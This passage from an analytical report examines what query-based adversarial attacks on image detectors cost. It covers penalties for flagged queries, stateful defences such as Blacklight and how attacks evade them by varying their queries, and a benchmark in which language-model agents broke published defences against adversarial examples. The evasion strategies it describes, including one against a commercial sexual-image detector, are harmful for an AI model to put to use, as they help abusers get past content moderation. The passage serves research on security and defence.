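Debenedetti and colleagues ran five published attacks that use only the detector's verdicts against an image classifier. In every attack, at least half of the queries would have been flagged. For the Boundary Attack, it was 3,843 of 4,555 queries, or 84%. The fastest way to find where the verdict changes is to repeatedly halve the interval between an accepted picture and a blocked one, but about half of those queries are blocked. An attacker who instead starts from the accepted picture and moves in small steps triggers only one block but needs many more queries.

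For example, suppose there are 1,024 possible positions and an accepted query costs 1:

| Search | Queries, at most | Flagged | Cost if f = 10 | Cost if f = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the interval each time | 10 | About 5 | 60 | 5,010 |
| One small step at a time | 1,024 | 1 | 1,034 | 2,024 |
| Large steps, then small ones | 64 | 2 | 84 | 2,064 |

The fastest search costs the attacker the least if being blocked is a minor nuisance, but by far the most if being blocked is a serious problem.

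Debenedetti and colleagues make an educated guess, based on the published rules of Facebook and Twitter, that a flagged query counts against an attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one. Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day, and they assume that it suspended accounts after five to ten violations. One day's posts therefore give a ratio of only 240 to 480, so the estimate holds only for an attack that runs for several days.

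They also tested a commercial detector of sexual images on 200 pictures. An existing attack needed 225 queries for a typical picture, and the detector flagged 172 of them. Their modified version needed 311 queries, and the detector flagged 79. The service didn't punish flagged queries, but Facebook restricted an account for a day after seven violations. Under that rule, the existing attack would get about 25 accounts restricted per picture and the modified one about 12. The changes to the pictures were noticeable but left the content clear enough for advertising such material.

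Using twelve accounts for one picture may be acceptable if the picture is valuable, but not if an advertiser wants thousands of different pictures. Random noise sometimes fooled such detectors without any search, as the previous section described.

Attacks that minimise the L2 size of the change are harder to adapt. One modified version cut flagged queries by about a third but made more than 1,400 times as many ordinary queries. By the published figures, it saves money only if a flagged query costs at least about 3,300 times as much as an ordinary one. That ratio is within the estimated range but far from certain.

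A transfer attack avoids these costs, unless the attacker trains the substitute on the target's answers and so has to pay for blocked examples.

Published query counts may also be too low. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* notes that recent studies reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. It argues that common mistakes inflated such results and that the attacks work less well on real cloud services.

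### Defences that look for repeated queries

An operator can also make the search riskier for the attacker. Query attacks send many slightly different versions of one input, so *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed keeping a record of past queries and checking it for signs that someone is building an adversarial example. The original version checked each account separately, so an attacker could evade it by using several accounts. A later system, Blacklight, computes short fingerprints from parts of each picture and compares them with those from all users.

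Attackers have adapted to stateful defenses. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) reached the conclusion in its title. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes an attack that randomly varies its queries so that their fingerprints don't match. The attack evaded Blacklight, which caught nearly every run of the competing attacks.

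The operator can respond by flagging queries that are less alike, but this also flags more innocent users. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attacks such a defence can detect at a given false positive rate. The defence is hard to apply to security cameras because consecutive frames are nearly identical even when nobody is attacking.

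Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, try to solve this with a second check. An attacker chooses each query based on the previous answers, so the model's scores follow a pattern over time. They expect the scores of ordinary, similar frames to vary independently. Their system detected all the attacks in its main tests with a false positive rate of at most 6%, compared with 42% for an earlier defence.

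The assumption about ordinary frames is doubtful, because a person who walks towards a camera may also produce steadily rising scores. A 6% false alarm rate is also high when attacks are rare. If one in 1,000 sequences of queries were an attack, there would be about 60 false alarms for each correct one. An operator could slow down the flagged accounts or ask their users to prove they are human, but couldn't reasonably close them all.

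Monitoring and penalties for flagged queries may work better together than either does alone. An attacker who moves in small steps to avoid being blocked sends more queries that are nearly identical, so a monitor has more to detect. Neither measure affects someone who tests a camera at home, unless the camera sends its pictures to the manufacturer.

### AI agents as attack labour

The contests suggest that skilled labour is a large part of what an attack requires, and AI agents can now do some of that labour. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could break defences against adversarial examples without human help. An agent received a defence's source code and 1,000 images, and had to write a program that altered the images within a small limit. The agent succeeded if the defended model's accuracy fell below half its normal level.

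The collection contained 24 defences that researchers had rewritten as exercises and 51 in the messy code that came with research papers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the exercises (75%). Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the research code, breaking 11 of 51. Fees ranged from $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. Even at the highest fee, 11 successes in 51 attempts would cost about $17 each, not counting the computer or the researchers' work in building the agent.

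The agents failed mainly at software engineering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the 51 defences to run in the required form and could calculate a usable gradient for 22. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of a software library, because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't have. Newer agents are much better at this kind of work, so their success rate is probably far higher than the one measured in 2025.

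The agents also had the source code and could test as often as they liked. The benchmark therefore measures the cost of the labour in a white-box attack and leaves out the cost of getting that access.

AI also makes simple tricks cheaper. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) notes that language models write persuasive text in various languages at minimal cost, which helps phishers who never think about the detector.

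Cutting the cost of both attacks by the same percentage would also change the comparison. If AI cut both invented costs by 90%, the trick would cost 5 and the optimised attack 60. At a prize of 1,000, the optimised attack would gain 840 and the trick 495, and the break-even prize would fall from 1,375 to about 138. But an attacker with unlimited attempts would still prefer the trick, which would cost an average of 10 per success, compared with 67 for the optimised attack. Cheaper labour therefore favours optimised attacks mostly where attackers have few attempts or lose a lot by failing.

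An agent still faces the other obstacles. It can't see a verdict that the system never reveals, and a blocked upload counts against its account as it would against a person's. These obstacles are smallest for a device the attacker owns, where most of the work is often extracting the model and testing changes. The manufacturer can use the same agents to attack its own detector before release, with full access to the model.
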